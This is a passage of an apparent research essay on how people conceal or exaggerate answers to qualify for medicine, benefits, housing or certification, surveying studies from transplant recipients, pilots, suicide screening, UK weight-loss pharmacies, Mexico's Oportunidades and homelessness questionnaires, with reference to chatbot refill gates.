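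Donated livers are scarce, so transplant candidates who drink have a reason to hide it. Patients who already have their new liver have less to lose, but some still conceal drinking. *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease* (2025) reports that, among 213 American recipients, 29% of those who tested positive for alcohol denied drinking. In a Spanish group of 136 recipients, 46% of those clinicians had labelled abstinent tested positive.

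Transplant candidates might conceal more drinking than recipients because they have more at stake, but figures from recipients cannot show that. Recipients may hide their drinking out of shame or to avoid disappointing the people who provided the transplant.

Some of the patients who denied drinking may also have been telling the truth. In the American group, the test had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96% for recent moderate-to-heavy drinking. If 200 of 1,000 recipients drank that much, the test would correctly flag 146 of them and wrongly flag 32 of the other 800. About 18% of the positive results would therefore be false.

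The real number of false positives is probably lower. The researchers judged the test partly by what patients and people close to them reported, so a correct positive result from a patient who fooled everyone would count as a false positive. Biomarker studies in general have this problem, since an error rate based on self-report partly reflects the dishonesty the test is supposed to reveal.

The test can also miss drinking. *Phosphatidylethanol versus clinical criteria to diagnose alcohol use relapse after liver transplantation* (2026) followed 143 recipients and found that the blood test and the clinical criteria disagreed in 45 cases. In 34 of them, the clinical criteria pointed to a relapse but the test was negative. In the other 11, only the test was positive. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient who denies drinking is telling the truth.

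The Spanish figure is a reason for caution about Utah's physician reviews. The Spanish clinicians were following patients after major surgery and still labelled many as abstinent who then tested positive. A physician who reviews a refill request from the answers in a chat has less information.

### Pilots who want to keep their medical certificate

Of these groups, pilots face the decision most like the one at a refill gate. They cannot fly without a current medical certificate, and the examiner relies heavily on what they declare. Honest answers can keep them from working. KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* (2026) reports that US pilots may have to stop flying for three months if they change the dose of an antidepressant.

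William Hoffman and colleagues published the best-known survey of American pilots in 2022. *Healthcare Avoidance and Stress Risks in the New Zealand Population of Pilots* (Bongers, 2025) describes its four questions, which covered informal medical care, flying with a symptom that deserved evaluation, use of prescription medicines, and withholding or misrepresenting information on a health questionnaire. Hoffman's team counted anyone who answered "yes" to at least one question as avoiding healthcare out of fear for their certificate, and 56.1% of the pilots who took part did so.

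*Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (Practical Neurology, 2023) reports on a survey of more than 3,600 pilots by Hoffman's group. The survey covered several behaviours, only some of which were concealment. Of the pilots surveyed, 26.8% had misrepresented or withheld information, and 7% had not disclosed a prescription medicine.

Avoiding doctors is in some ways a harder problem than lying to them. A pilot who never sees a psychiatrist has no diagnosis to declare and can fill in much of the form truthfully. Similarly, if patients learn that a new diagnosis blocks a refill, some may put off the appointment where they would be diagnosed, and no record would contradict their answers.

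Health care avoidance was more common among pilots who had more to lose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 66% of paid civilian pilots had avoided care, compared with 44% of unpaid ones, who may fly only for recreation. A separate analysis of 264 military pilots, *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* (Hoffman, Aden and colleagues, 2023), found that 72% had avoided care and 42.5% had withheld information at a medical screening.

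This is suggestive, though people who fly for a living probably have more medical examinations, and so more chances to hide something. Recruitment is a bigger weakness, because the researchers advertised on social media channels that pilots use and through Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance about the medical system had more reason to respond. Hoffman, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, found nearly the same rate of avoidance in Canada (55%) as in the United States (56%). But both surveys relied on volunteers, so the same bias could have affected both.

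Strand, Lystrup and Martinussen (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Self-Reported Medical Conditions in Aviation*, surveyed by email 9,027 people who had held or applied for an aviation medical certificate in the previous five years, nearly the whole Norwegian register. Of the 1,616 who replied, 11.6% admitted withholding or under-reporting something to an examiner. Alcohol and other drug use was the most common subject (5.4%), followed by physical health (4.2%) and mental health (3.3%).

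The Norwegian figure is less than half the American one. Strand and colleagues consider it a minimum, partly because the survey had links to the aviation authority and an admission could amount to confessing fraud. Only 17.9% of the people they contacted replied, so the figure isn't a reliable national estimate. But the stakes again made a difference, with 15.9% of commercial pilots admitting under-reporting compared with 4.6% of private pilots.

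Money does not seem to explain all under-reporting. Some commercial pilots have insurance that pays out if they lose their licence for medical reasons, which should reduce the financial risk of being honest. Yet 17.6% of insured commercial pilots admitted under-reporting, compared with 10.2% of uninsured ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Strand and colleagues adjusted for other factors. They suggest that pilots also fear losing their professional identity, which insurance cannot replace. If so, V in the inequality includes more than pay.

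Pilots who found their examiner supportive were less likely to have held something back. This may be because supportive examiners get more honest answers, but it may also be because pilots with something to hide come to see the examiner as an opponent.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a 2025 article, reports on an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots. In the survey, 28.3% did not want to tell the examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. When asked about a procedure guaranteed not to affect their careers, 54.0% said they were willing to report symptoms. This was only a stated intention, and no regulator could easily make that promise to a pilot who was unfit to fly.

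Some of the fear may come from misunderstanding the rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration told Reuters that most mental health conditions do not disqualify a pilot once treated. A pilot who does not believe this will underestimate a_h, the chance of access after an honest answer. In September 2026 the US Senate passed bills meant to encourage pilots to seek care and give them clearer guidance on approved medicines, though the House still had to vote on them, KSL noted.

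Autopsies can detect drugs that pilots did not report. Strand and colleagues cite Canfield and coauthors' study of 4,143 pilots who died in accidents. Toxicologists found psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind, in 223 of them, only 14 of whom had reported such a drug. They found heart medicines in 149 pilots, 69 of whom had reported them.

The difference between the two rates suggests that pilots hid the drugs most likely to ground them, because forgetting alone should have produced similar rates. However, some pilots may have started a psychotropic drug after their last examination or taken it only occasionally. Pilots who died in accidents may also differ from other pilots.

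*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* similarly works backwards from crashes, linking about 5% of fatal US general aviation accidents in 2015 to health problems that the pilot had not reported. This figure measures harm, but it cannot show how many pilots conceal a condition, because most who do will never crash.

A patient who answers honestly when requesting a refill has to wait for a clinician, while a pilot who does the same may lose months of work. The figures for pilots probably overstate how many people would conceal something to avoid a short delay. They may better reflect concealment among patients who believe that escalation means losing the drug altogether.

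### Suicidal thoughts

The Levy surveys also covered suicidal thoughts. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) counted only people who had experienced them, so these percentages are easier to use than the ones for missed pills. Of these people, 37.8% in the Mechanical Turk sample and 37.0% in the older sample had at some time avoided telling a clinician.

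The reasons for withholding cover suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse and sexual assault combined. Embarrassment was the most common, at over 70% in both samples. More than half the time, people did not want the information in their medical record, compared with about a third for the everyday matters in the 2018 article. More than half the time, they also wanted to avoid a difficult next step, such as taking antidepressants or seeing a therapist. Avoiding a next step should matter less to refill patients, who already take the drug and want more of it.

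"Avoided telling" can also mean the person never raised the subject. A refill chatbot asks directly, so a patient has to disclose the thoughts or deny them. Some people who would have kept quiet may be unwilling to lie. Others who might have told their own doctor may say "no" because a "yes" holds up the prescription.

#### The fear of forced hospitalisation

Many people who hide the truth mainly fear what the listener will do next. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical article about the care of suicidal patients, cites a study of psychotherapy clients. Of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts, 70% said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. The 70% covers only clients who had concealed these thoughts, so it does not show how common concealment is.

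Recent studies have found the same fear in very different groups. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (2026) analysed TikTok posts, in which avoiding hospital was the most prominent reason for not disclosing. Some people said they had gone into hospital after answering honestly and regretted their honesty. People with bad experiences may be more likely to post about them, so the posts are a poor guide to how often disclosure leads to hospital. But a patient who sees them may raise their estimate of R, the other losses from disclosure.

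In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (2026), a study meant to inform automated tools for people in crisis, young adults feared that a professional would report them or have them hospitalised, and many did not know the rules. One student at university away from home was holding back from a new counsellor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her." A refill patient faces the same uncertainty if the chatbot does not explain what happens after a "yes".

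Other people keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with hospital. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of young people about what they tell mental health professionals, the most common reason was doubt that the professional would keep the information confidential (25.9%). Others believed that the thoughts interfered with their lives less than their other problems did (15.8%), or that the thoughts would eventually pass (15.6%). Reassurance about hospital would do little to encourage disclosure from people who see nothing worth reporting.

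There is less research than one might expect on why people stay silent. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* (2024), a review of research in general practice, found that only four of its studies, a tenth of the total, reported reasons. In one, men feared immediate hospitalisation and seeming less masculine. In another, Richards and colleagues found that patients weighed the risk of stigma, judgement and hospitalisation against the chance of getting support. The timing and context of the question also affected whether patients disclosed. This account fits the inequality well, but it relies on what patients said about their decisions, not on an experiment that changed the consequences.

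#### Partial answers

Patients sometimes disclose only part of the truth. *I just held it to myself* (2026) reports interviews with people who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour around pregnancy and birth. One told a therapist about the thoughts but not how serious her intentions were. Another played down thoughts of harming herself because she feared someone would see her screening results and commit her. She had no plan to act on them and believed hospital would make things worse then.

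The second woman gave a milder answer to correct for a system she expected to overreact, and she did not think she was hiding anything dangerous. This is a problem for anyone designing a screen, because a clinician who receives her answer cannot tell her apart from the first woman, who hid how close she was to acting.

Both answers resemble the partial lies in the die-rolling experiments. A refill chatbot that offers several levels of severity lets patients tell the same kind of lie. Their answers may reveal some thoughts that a yes-or-no question would miss but still understate the danger.

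#### Denials before an attempt or a death

When someone denies suicidal intent shortly before an attempt or a death, it is risky to infer from the outcome what they were thinking when they answered, even though the denial looks like the clearest evidence of concealment. *When the clinician becomes the manager* warns that a patient can complete a safety plan, appear cooperative and confidently deny any intent before a fatal act.

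Suicidal thoughts can come and go, so someone may truthfully answer "no" and be in crisis days later. Most people who are screened answer "no". If 97% do, about 97% of later attempts would follow a "no" even if the answers were unrelated to risk. A high rate of denial among people who died by suicide is evidence that a "no" offers little safety, but it cannot show how many of them lied.

Better evidence comes from people who later explain that an earlier answer was false. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), clinicians who treat people with military ties described learning weeks later that a client had been having suicidal thoughts for a while and had been afraid to say so. A change in the client's condition cannot explain why the client's account changed. However, these reports depend on the clinicians' memories and leave out clients who never came forward.

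#### What the figures would mean for a refill question

The earlier example of 1,000 refill patients assumed that 40% of the people the question would have caught concealed their suicidal thoughts. The 37% in the Levy surveys is close to that, and would cut a sensitivity of 90% to about 57%. If refill patients behaved like the soldiers in Warner's study, perhaps three in four of whom concealed such thoughts, sensitivity would fall to about 23%.

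Neither figure can be used to predict what will happen in Utah, because the Levy figure covers a lifetime of contact with clinicians and the soldiers were filling in a compulsory form in a war zone. The fear of hospital seems the finding most likely to apply there, because when a chatbot escalates a "yes", a human clinician sees it. A patient who knows this may be no more open with the software than with a doctor.

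## How people shape answers to qualify for medicine, benefits or housing

Many services, unlike the Utah refill gates, favour people who report enough problems to qualify. An online pharmacy asks whether a customer is heavy enough for a weight-loss drug, and a homelessness service asks how ill a person is before offering a home. Applicants to these services have a reason to exaggerate their need and conceal whatever makes them look better off, though shame can hold them back.

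In most of the cases described below, a person made the final decision, though a questionnaire or formula had often done much of the sorting first.

### False answers on weight-loss questionnaires

Many people in the UK buy weight-loss injections such as Wegovy and Mounjaro from online pharmacies. The medicines regulator licenses the drugs for people with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, and for some overweight people with a related condition such as high blood pressure. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person 1.70 m tall who weighs 80 kg has a BMI of 27.7, and would need to weigh about 87 kg to reach 30. That person could easily add 7 kg to their weight on a web form, or report a condition they don't have.

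In 2024 the consumer organisation Which? tested how easily a false weight would pass. As Loth and Spary describe in *What to know about accessing weight-loss jabs privately*, a researcher applied to seven online pharmacies with a false name, false GP details and a false weight. Two refused the request, and the researcher could not submit it to two others because they required photo ID first. The remaining three approved it, but two of them did not post the drug because the fake name failed their identity checks, while the third posted Wegovy.

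The identity checks stopped the researcher at four pharmacies, but they would not stop a real customer who gave their own name and lied only about their weight. Three of the five pharmacies that reached a decision on the prescription accepted the false weight. Most of the seven pharmacies asked for photographs of the customer, and some wanted one taken on scales, which the researcher faked.

Real patients do this too, though nobody has counted how many. Vicky Price, an emergency consultant, told Loth and Spary that most of the people she had treated for problems with these drugs were of normal weight. She said some had lied to online pharmacies, and others had bought the drugs from beauticians and other less reputable sellers. Her account is evidence of harm, but she sees only people who fall ill, so it can't show how common lying is.

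Some online pharmacies supplied weight-loss injections to people who did not qualify and had answered honestly. Patient Safety Learning's *Online UK pharmacies prescribing weight loss jabs to people with healthy BMI* summarises a Guardian investigation in which a reporter got a prescription after truthfully giving a BMI of about 20.

People with eating disorders may overstate their weight to qualify for weight-loss drugs and hide the disorder that should rule them out. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Staying safe with online pharmacies* warns that people who restrict their eating or purge may want these drugs, and that a questionnaire may not identify them.

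### The regulator's 2025 demand for verification

The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, tightened its rules in February 2025. Its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) bars prescribers from relying on a questionnaire alone for weight-loss medicines and several other groups of drugs, and requires them to independently verify what the patient has told them.

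For some drugs, the prescriber can meet that requirement by talking with the patient. A conversation lets the prescriber ask follow-up questions, but the patient still controls the answers, so it isn't verification as defined earlier. The rule for weight-loss medicines is stricter. A phone call isn't enough, and the prescriber must confirm weight, height or BMI another way, such as through a video consultation, an in-person appointment, clinical records or the patient's GP.

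The GPhC's *Providing weight management services FAQs* also rule out relying on a photograph or pre-recorded video for a first supply. The customer could edit either, and it is hard to judge weight from an image, especially for people with a BMI between 25 and 30. At least some services can check weight live. The digital programme described in *Real-world, digital-first delivery of GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy in women* had a non-medical supervisor confirm each patient's weight by video, and excluded anyone whose weight could not be confirmed.

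Which? went undercover again after the rule changed. This time the tester gave a true weight, in the overweight range, but falsely claimed to have high blood pressure and gave a fake GP address. Four pharmacies sent the drug. Four others refused a consultation without genuine GP details, and two asked for proof of the blood pressure diagnosis.

Only the last two pharmacies asked for evidence of the claim that made the tester eligible. A customer with a real GP might have got further with the four pharmacies that objected to the address, though they might then have contacted the GP. One pharmacy that had refused the false weight in 2024 supplied the drug on the false diagnosis. Now that pharmacies check weight more carefully, medical history seems to be easier to lie about.

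The lie may not have mattered at one of the four suppliers, which told Which? that it treats anyone with a BMI of 25 or more, with or without a related condition. Another said it relied on the "integrity and honesty of our patients" and that giving false information breached its terms. In the earlier inequality, that pharmacy was relying on the discomfort of lying (m) and a penalty (S), with almost no chance of the patient getting caught (p).

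In April 2026 the regulator, the GPhC, published *Weight management medicines and services*, a review of its inspections and of the complaints it received in 2024 and 2025. The review counted 1,307 complaints that mentioned weight-loss medicines or services, and 11% of these were about checks on BMI. Complaints about BMI checks rose from February 2025, when the new guidance made more people aware of the requirement. The review used only people's initial reports, not the outcomes of investigations, so the figures can't show how many customers lied.

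One concern was that a questionnaire listed the medicines that would disqualify a customer, which made it easier to give a false answer. Other concerns were about checks that burdened honest people. Pharmacies had rejected weights that wheelchair users recorded on a hoist scale, and had asked customers for photographs in their underwear. Some wrongly claimed that the regulator required these photographs. GP practices also complained that online prescribers were asking them to decide whether the drugs were suitable.

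Stricter checks may also lead some people to get medicine elsewhere. In an Ipsos poll of 2,161 adults, reported by The Independent in *New Year weight-loss resolutions spark doctor warning over fake online jabs*, almost one in ten said they would buy weight-loss drugs through platforms such as Facebook or TikTok if they could not get a prescription. The poll recorded only what people said they would do, but anyone who bought the drugs this way would get no medical screening.

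### Online forms for a GP appointment

Patients in the UK often have to fill in an online form before they can see a GP. Practice staff read the form and decide how urgent the case is, and some practices now use AI to help. Patients submitted almost 6 million of these forms in July 2025, up from 3.4 million a year earlier (Archer, Kessler and colleagues, 2026, *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*).

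Archer and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients with anxiety or depression around Bristol in 2023. Some practitioners said patients exaggerated their symptoms to be seen sooner, and some patients said they chose certain words or phrases for the same reason. One woman said of the form, "I have to kind of bend it (laughs) to make it work." She had found a way to describe her mood that seemed to get her an appointment.

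Her description may have been true. A patient who learns which true statement gets attention and says it first is not exaggerating, but the practice may find it as hard to tell how urgent the case is as if she were. Interviews with 21 people cannot show how common it is for patients to exaggerate or to reorder true statements in this way.

Other patients wrote less because they did not know who would read the form. Some wondered whether the replies came from an AI. Most practitioners said that short answers made it hard to judge risk and could lead them to underestimate how urgently someone needed help. The same form can therefore make one patient look more urgent and another less urgent, even when the second is in greater danger.

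People can also have a motive to understate symptoms. Many forms begin with questions meant to send emergencies straight to emergency care. Someone who wants a GP appointment and is sure the problem isn't an emergency has a reason to answer "no" to all of them. In *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care*, patients called these questions stupid, unnecessary and repetitive, and one woman complained that the form asked whether she was breathing. Such irritation could lead people to click through without reading, but it isn't evidence that anyone denied a real emergency.

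### Feigned symptoms in disability and ADHD assessments

People claiming disability benefits or compensation may gain money by appearing more impaired than they are. Students seeking a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may gain stimulant medicine or extra exam time. Estimates of the share of people who feign or exaggerate symptoms in these assessments range from almost none to about half.

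Mittenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration*, asked American neuropsychologists about more than 33,000 cases they had seen in a year. The neuropsychologists judged that people had probably feigned or exaggerated in 30% of disability cases and 29% of personal injury cases, but in 8% of medical cases where no claim was involved. The difference fits the idea that people exaggerate more when they have something to gain, but examiners who expect claimants to exaggerate may also be quicker to see it.

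Later reviewers read such evidence differently. Larrabee and colleagues (2009) put the rate of malingering at 40%, plus or minus 10 points, in settings where people have something to gain. Young (2015) argued for 15%, plus or minus 15 points, in disability-related assessments. In ADHD assessments, Sullivan and colleagues (2007) found that 47.6% of a small group of college students failed a validity test, while Marshall and colleagues (2010) judged the effort of 22% of adults to be suspect.

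Validity tests come in two main kinds. One is a task that looks hard but that most people with a genuine impairment can do. The other is a list of symptoms that real patients rarely report. The failure rate depends on who takes the test, where the examiner sets the cut-off and how many tests each person takes.

Suppose a test catches 60% of people who feign and clears 90% of those who do not. If 10 of 100 claimants feign, 6 of them fail, along with 9 honest claimants. The failure rate is 15%, and most of those who fail are honest. If 40 of the 100 feign, 24 of them fail, along with 6 honest claimants. The failure rate is 30%, and four in five of those who fail are feigning.

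The number of tests can matter even more. If an examiner gives five such tests and their errors are independent, 41% of honest claimants will fail at least one and 8% will fail two or more. In practice the same people tend to fail several tests, so the gap would be smaller, but two clinics could still report very different rates for similar patients if one counts a single failure and the other requires two.

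Psychiatrists define malingering as deliberately producing false or grossly exaggerated symptoms for an outside reward such as money or drugs. Failing a test for it does not prove intent, because the test records only a low score or an unusual set of answers. A person may fail because of pain, exhaustion or severe impairment, or because they saw no point in trying. Someone who does exaggerate may still have the condition, and may overstate it because they fear that the examiner won't believe them.

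The strongest evidence of deliberate failure comes from tests with two answers to choose from on each question. Someone who guesses throughout should get about half right. A person who scores far below that probably knew many of the answers and chose the wrong ones, though examiners can't tell why from the score. Few people score that low, so examiners usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

### Reported and observed household goods in Mexico

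The best evidence from a real eligibility system comes from Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families who kept their children in school and attended health clinics. *Subsidios condicionales a los pobres* (Martinelli, 2009) describes how the programme chose families when it expanded in cities in 2002. Applicants answered questions about their household at a registration desk, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty index. Within weeks, staff visited the homes of families who scored as poor, verified their answers and made a final decision.

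The programme used a formula because it could not reliably observe what poor families earned or spent. Statisticians begin with a sample of households whose spending they do know. They work out how well visible features predict that spending, such as the number of people per room, the floor material and the appliances. In simplified form:

predicted spending ÷ poverty line = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

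Each x is a feature of the household, and each w is the weight the statisticians estimated for it. A household with a result below 1 counts as poor. Owning a car raises the result, so an applicant who hides a car looks poorer.

*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compared what applicants said at the desk with what staff recorded in their homes. Blattman reproduces the rates for each item in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*.

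| Families who had the item but denied it | | Families who lacked the item but claimed it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | Toilet | 39% |
| Truck | 82% | Tap water | 32% |
| Video recorder | 80% | Gas stove | 29% |
| Satellite TV | 74% | Concrete floor | 25% |
| Phone | 73% | Refrigerator | 12% |
| Washing machine | 53% | | |

The left side of the table is what one would expect from people who want to qualify. The right side is more surprising, because these applicants made themselves look less poor and so hurt their own chances. Martinelli and Parker attribute this to embarrassment. The Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, which summarises a talk by the two economists, notes that most people in poor urban neighbourhoods had the items that applicants falsely claimed to have. Lacking a toilet may be more shameful when most neighbours have one.

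#### Who got a home visit

The rates for hidden goods are probably too high for applicants as a whole, because staff visited only families whose answers made them look poor. In a hypothetical example, 200 applicants own a car and half deny it. All 100 who deny it score as poor and get a visit, but only 20 of the 100 who admit it do. Staff would then find cars at 120 homes, and 100 of those families (83%) would have denied owning one, compared with 50% of all car owners.

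For embarrassed applicants, the bias probably runs the other way. Home visits could correct false answers that helped an applicant qualify, but a family that falsely claimed to have a toilet and tap water might have scored as too well off to get a visit. Martinelli warns that the programme may have excluded eligible families this way.

Random visits to some of the rejected families would have revealed the problem. Most operators have little reason to pay for such visits, because an operator worried about fraud will concentrate on the people it admits.

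#### What happened when more money was at stake

The payments averaged about a quarter of what recipient families had spent before they joined. Some families had more to gain than others, because school grants rose with a child's grade and were larger for girls than for boys in most secondary grades.

Martinelli and Parker found that larger benefits led applicants to hide more of the goods they owned and to claim fewer that they didn't own. In the inequality, a higher V makes the money matter more relative to the embarrassment. Their 2006 working paper of the same title reports that the effect on hidden goods was statistically significant across a variety of specifications. Larger rewards made little difference in the die-rolling games that Abeler and colleagues reviewed, but evidence from a payment worth a quarter of a family's spending may be a better guide to how people behave when an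 AI system controls access to medicine, benefits or services.

However, the programme did not assign benefits at random. Families with larger grants had more children or older ones, and may have differed in other ways that affected their answers.

#### How much was simply error

People make mistakes about household goods even when they have no reason to lie. Silverio Murillo compared what husbands and wives said about the same home. A refrigerator was reported by 63.2% of husbands and 65.5% of wives, but the couple disagreed in 21.5% of households. In 11.9% of all households, the wife reported one and the husband did not, so about a third of the husbands who said there was no refrigerator had a wife who said there was.

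Ordinary error could therefore explain all the false claims about refrigerators in the table, and perhaps some of those about toilets and water. A family that shares a neighbour's toilet might honestly answer "yes". Error is a much weaker explanation for the hidden goods, because few people forget they own a car. It also would not explain why larger benefits increased one kind of false answer and reduced the other.

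There is separate evidence that shame affects how people report benefits. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026) studied people who received benefits but did not say so in surveys, where the answer had no effect on their payments. Recipients were less likely to hide their benefits when more people around them also received benefits. This supports the idea that Mexican applicants were embarrassed to lack things their neighbours had, although the study was not about applications.

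Martinelli suggests that statisticians should allow for both kinds of misreporting when they set the weights in the formula. If most owners of an item deny having it, a "no" is weak evidence that an applicant lacks it. But he points out that people are also likely to be ashamed of lacking the items that are most useful to ask about, those whose absence is a clear sign of poverty.

People other than the applicant can also change the answers. Camacho and Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010) that some households in Colombia had their scores lowered after local officials learned the formula.

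### Housing questionnaires that reward painful admissions

Homelessness services in many parts of the United States have ranked people with the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index - Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions introduced it in 2013. A worker or volunteer reads out short questions about health, drug use, violence, legal trouble and risky behaviour such as exchanging sex for money. Each risk adds to a score, up to 17 for a single adult. A score of 8 or more pointed towards permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised home with continuing services. Scores from 4 to 7 pointed towards shorter-term help.

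Applicants for supportive housing have a reason to report every problem they have, and perhaps to invent others. But answering truthfully can mean telling a stranger about things that are humiliating, illegal or both. Someone with a true score of 9 who denies using drugs and exchanging sex for money may score 7 and lose priority for housing. In the inequality's terms, R and e are both large, and they work against V.

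The fear of other consequences can be reasonable. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes how Los Angeles used the questionnaire to match homeless people with housing. Applicants had to disclose intimate and sometimes criminal behaviour with no assurance of a home, and police could obtain some of the information without a warrant. A parent might also fear that an honest answer about drugs would bring in child protection services.

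Researchers have found problems with the scores but have rarely been able to show who concealed what. Brown and colleagues (2018) found that the tool's results in one Midwestern county were not very consistent when the same person answered more than once. The scores were also poor predictors of who would return to homelessness services after getting housing. Some people may have hidden problems in the first interview and disclosed them later, but their circumstances may also have changed, or a different interviewer may have asked the questions differently.

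*Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey et al., 2019) analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington. White people tended to score higher than people of colour, which gave them better access to supportive housing. People of colour may have disclosed less because they had more reason to distrust an official who asked about drugs or arrests. Or the questions may have covered white applicants' hardships better, in which case the two groups could have answered equally honestly and still received different scores. The total scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

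In late 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out its support for the tool. A replacement that still ranks people by what they admit would face the same difficulty. Records of hospital stays or shelter use could support some claims without requiring people to admit anything, but they would miss people who avoid hospitals and shelters.

### Gender clinics and the case for a false answer

In the 1960s and 1970s, several American university hospitals opened clinics that offered surgery to transgender patients. Clinicians worried about operating on the wrong people and looked for a particular life story. A typical patient accepted for male-to-female surgery had felt female since early childhood, disliked her male genitals and was attracted to men. Much of this picture came from Harry Benjamin, a doctor who published *The Transsexual Phenomenon* in 1966.

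The candidates matched Benjamin's description remarkably well. In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1991), an essay on the clinics, Sandy Stone explained that they had read Benjamin's book too and passed it among themselves. She wrote that the researchers took several years to realise this. An applicant today might similarly ask a chatbot what an assessor is looking for.

An earlier patient, known as Agnes, misled her clinicians about a physical fact. She came to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1958 with a feminine body and male genitals, and said her feminine features had developed by themselves at puberty. The psychiatrist Robert Stoller and his colleagues concluded that she had a rare intersex condition, and she had surgery in 1959. Years later she told Stoller that she had been taking her mother's oestrogen pills since she was about 12.

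The critics argue that a badly drawn eligibility rule produces false reports. The rule turns away some people who would benefit from treatment, such as a trans woman attracted to women. Because these people can't qualify honestly, they learn what story the clinic expects and tell it. The clinic then records another patient who fits the criteria and becomes more confident that the criteria are right. The false answers help individual patients but hide evidence that the rule is wrong.

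Dean Spade (2003) made a related point from personal experience in *Resisting Medicine, Re/modeling Gender*. Spade wanted chest surgery but did not have the conventional history that therapists expected to hear before approving treatment. On this view, whoever wrote the rule bears much of the responsibility for the false answers.

In *How many are lying to get Jabs*, an anonymous Mumsnet user, FightNight (2025), wrote that online pharmacies had refused her weight-loss injections because of a long-term mental health condition. She said she lied on the form because her psychiatrist had recommended the drug, and that she did not like having to. If her account is true, the form had no way to record the psychiatrist's recommendation, which might have justified an exception.

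#### The gatekeepers' reply

Clinicians who defended strict assessment replied that surgery was irreversible and that they would share responsibility if a patient regretted it. They also needed a true history to treat people safely. Agnes's doctors misunderstood her body because they did not know she had taken hormones. Her false answer also misled other doctors, because Stoller had used her case as evidence about the biological origins of gender identity.

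Applicants also sometimes misjudge whether a rule is wrong. A person with anorexia may be just as convinced as FightNight that a pharmacy's rule shouldn't apply to them. A prescriber who reads only the form can't tell the two apart, and a principle that allowed everyone to lie to get around rules they thought mistaken would excuse both. Lying is also harder to defend when the system rations something scarce, because another person may lose the home or appointment that the applicant gains.

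Critics can answer that regret after gender surgery appears to be rare. *Regret after Gender-affirmation Surgery* (Bustos et al., 2021) pooled 27 studies of 7,928 patients and estimated that about 1% regretted it. But many such studies lose touch with patients over time. Most of the patients had also passed some form of assessment, so we can't tell from this figure how many would regret surgery without one.

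The reply is strongest when a rule protects applicants from a serious danger they may not see. It is much weaker when the rule screens for something that has no bearing on whether treatment will help, as when the clinics treated attraction to men as a sign of a genuine case. A false answer about hormones could have put someone at medical risk in a way that a false answer about attraction did not.

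Norman Fisk, a psychiatrist at Stanford's clinic, came to accept part of the criticism. In 1974 he wrote that many patients had given rehearsed histories to match the diagnosis. He proposed a broader category, "gender dysphoria syndrome", which did not require the textbook story, and reported that patients became more candid once they no longer needed to tell it. This was his clinical impression, and he had no independent record of their lives to check the new accounts against.

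## How people learn which answers are accepted

Candidates at the American gender clinics could learn the accepted life story from Harry Benjamin's book. A person who applies for access alone, without such a guide, can only guess which answers matter.

In the inequality, learning which answers are accepted mainly changes a_c, the chance of access after concealing. The patient who wanted to renew an antidepressant had 45 points against concealing her suicidal thoughts. Suppose she doesn't know which answers are accepted, and puts her chance of a refill at 50% if she denies the thoughts and 40% if she admits them. Denying them is worth 10 points for access, plus the same 30 as before for avoiding hospital and embarrassment. The total of 40 is less than 45, so she tells the truth. Then a friend mentions getting a refill within minutes after answering "no" to the same question. She now puts her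 chance of a refill at 95% if she denies the thoughts, which raises the total to 85, so she conceals them.

### Feedback from the gate

Applicants can learn which answers are accepted by changing one answer after a refusal and seeing whether they are then approved. Consistency is a good reason to automate a decision, but it also makes the rule easier to learn this way. Suppose an applicant thinks there is an even chance that a certain answer is the accepted one. If human examiners approve people who give the accepted answer 70% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time, one approval raises the applicant's confidence from 50% to 64%, and three in a row raise it to 84%. If software applies a fixed rule that always approves the accepted answer and always refuses the other, a single approval is enough to show which answer is accepted.

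The questions can also reveal which answers are accepted. If a form ends as soon as an applicant ticks a box, they know which answer disqualified them, but if the refusal comes after the last question and without a reason, any of several answers could be responsible. The wording can reveal even more. The British weight-loss questionnaire, for example, listed the medicines that would disqualify a customer. However, withholding the reason for a refusal also prevents an honest applicant who misread a question from finding and correcting the mistake.

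People also draw false conclusions about which answers are accepted. A patient whose second request succeeds may credit new wording when the cause was a different clinician on duty. People who read a forum post by someone who was approved can't tell from it how many others gave the same answer and were refused.

### Advice from people who have seen more cases

A caseworker who has helped 200 people apply for housing has seen far more outcomes than any one applicant, and the same is true of a lawyer who handles injury claims. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues, 2008) states that lawyers in brain injury cases routinely coach clients on how to approach neuropsychological tests to their advantage.

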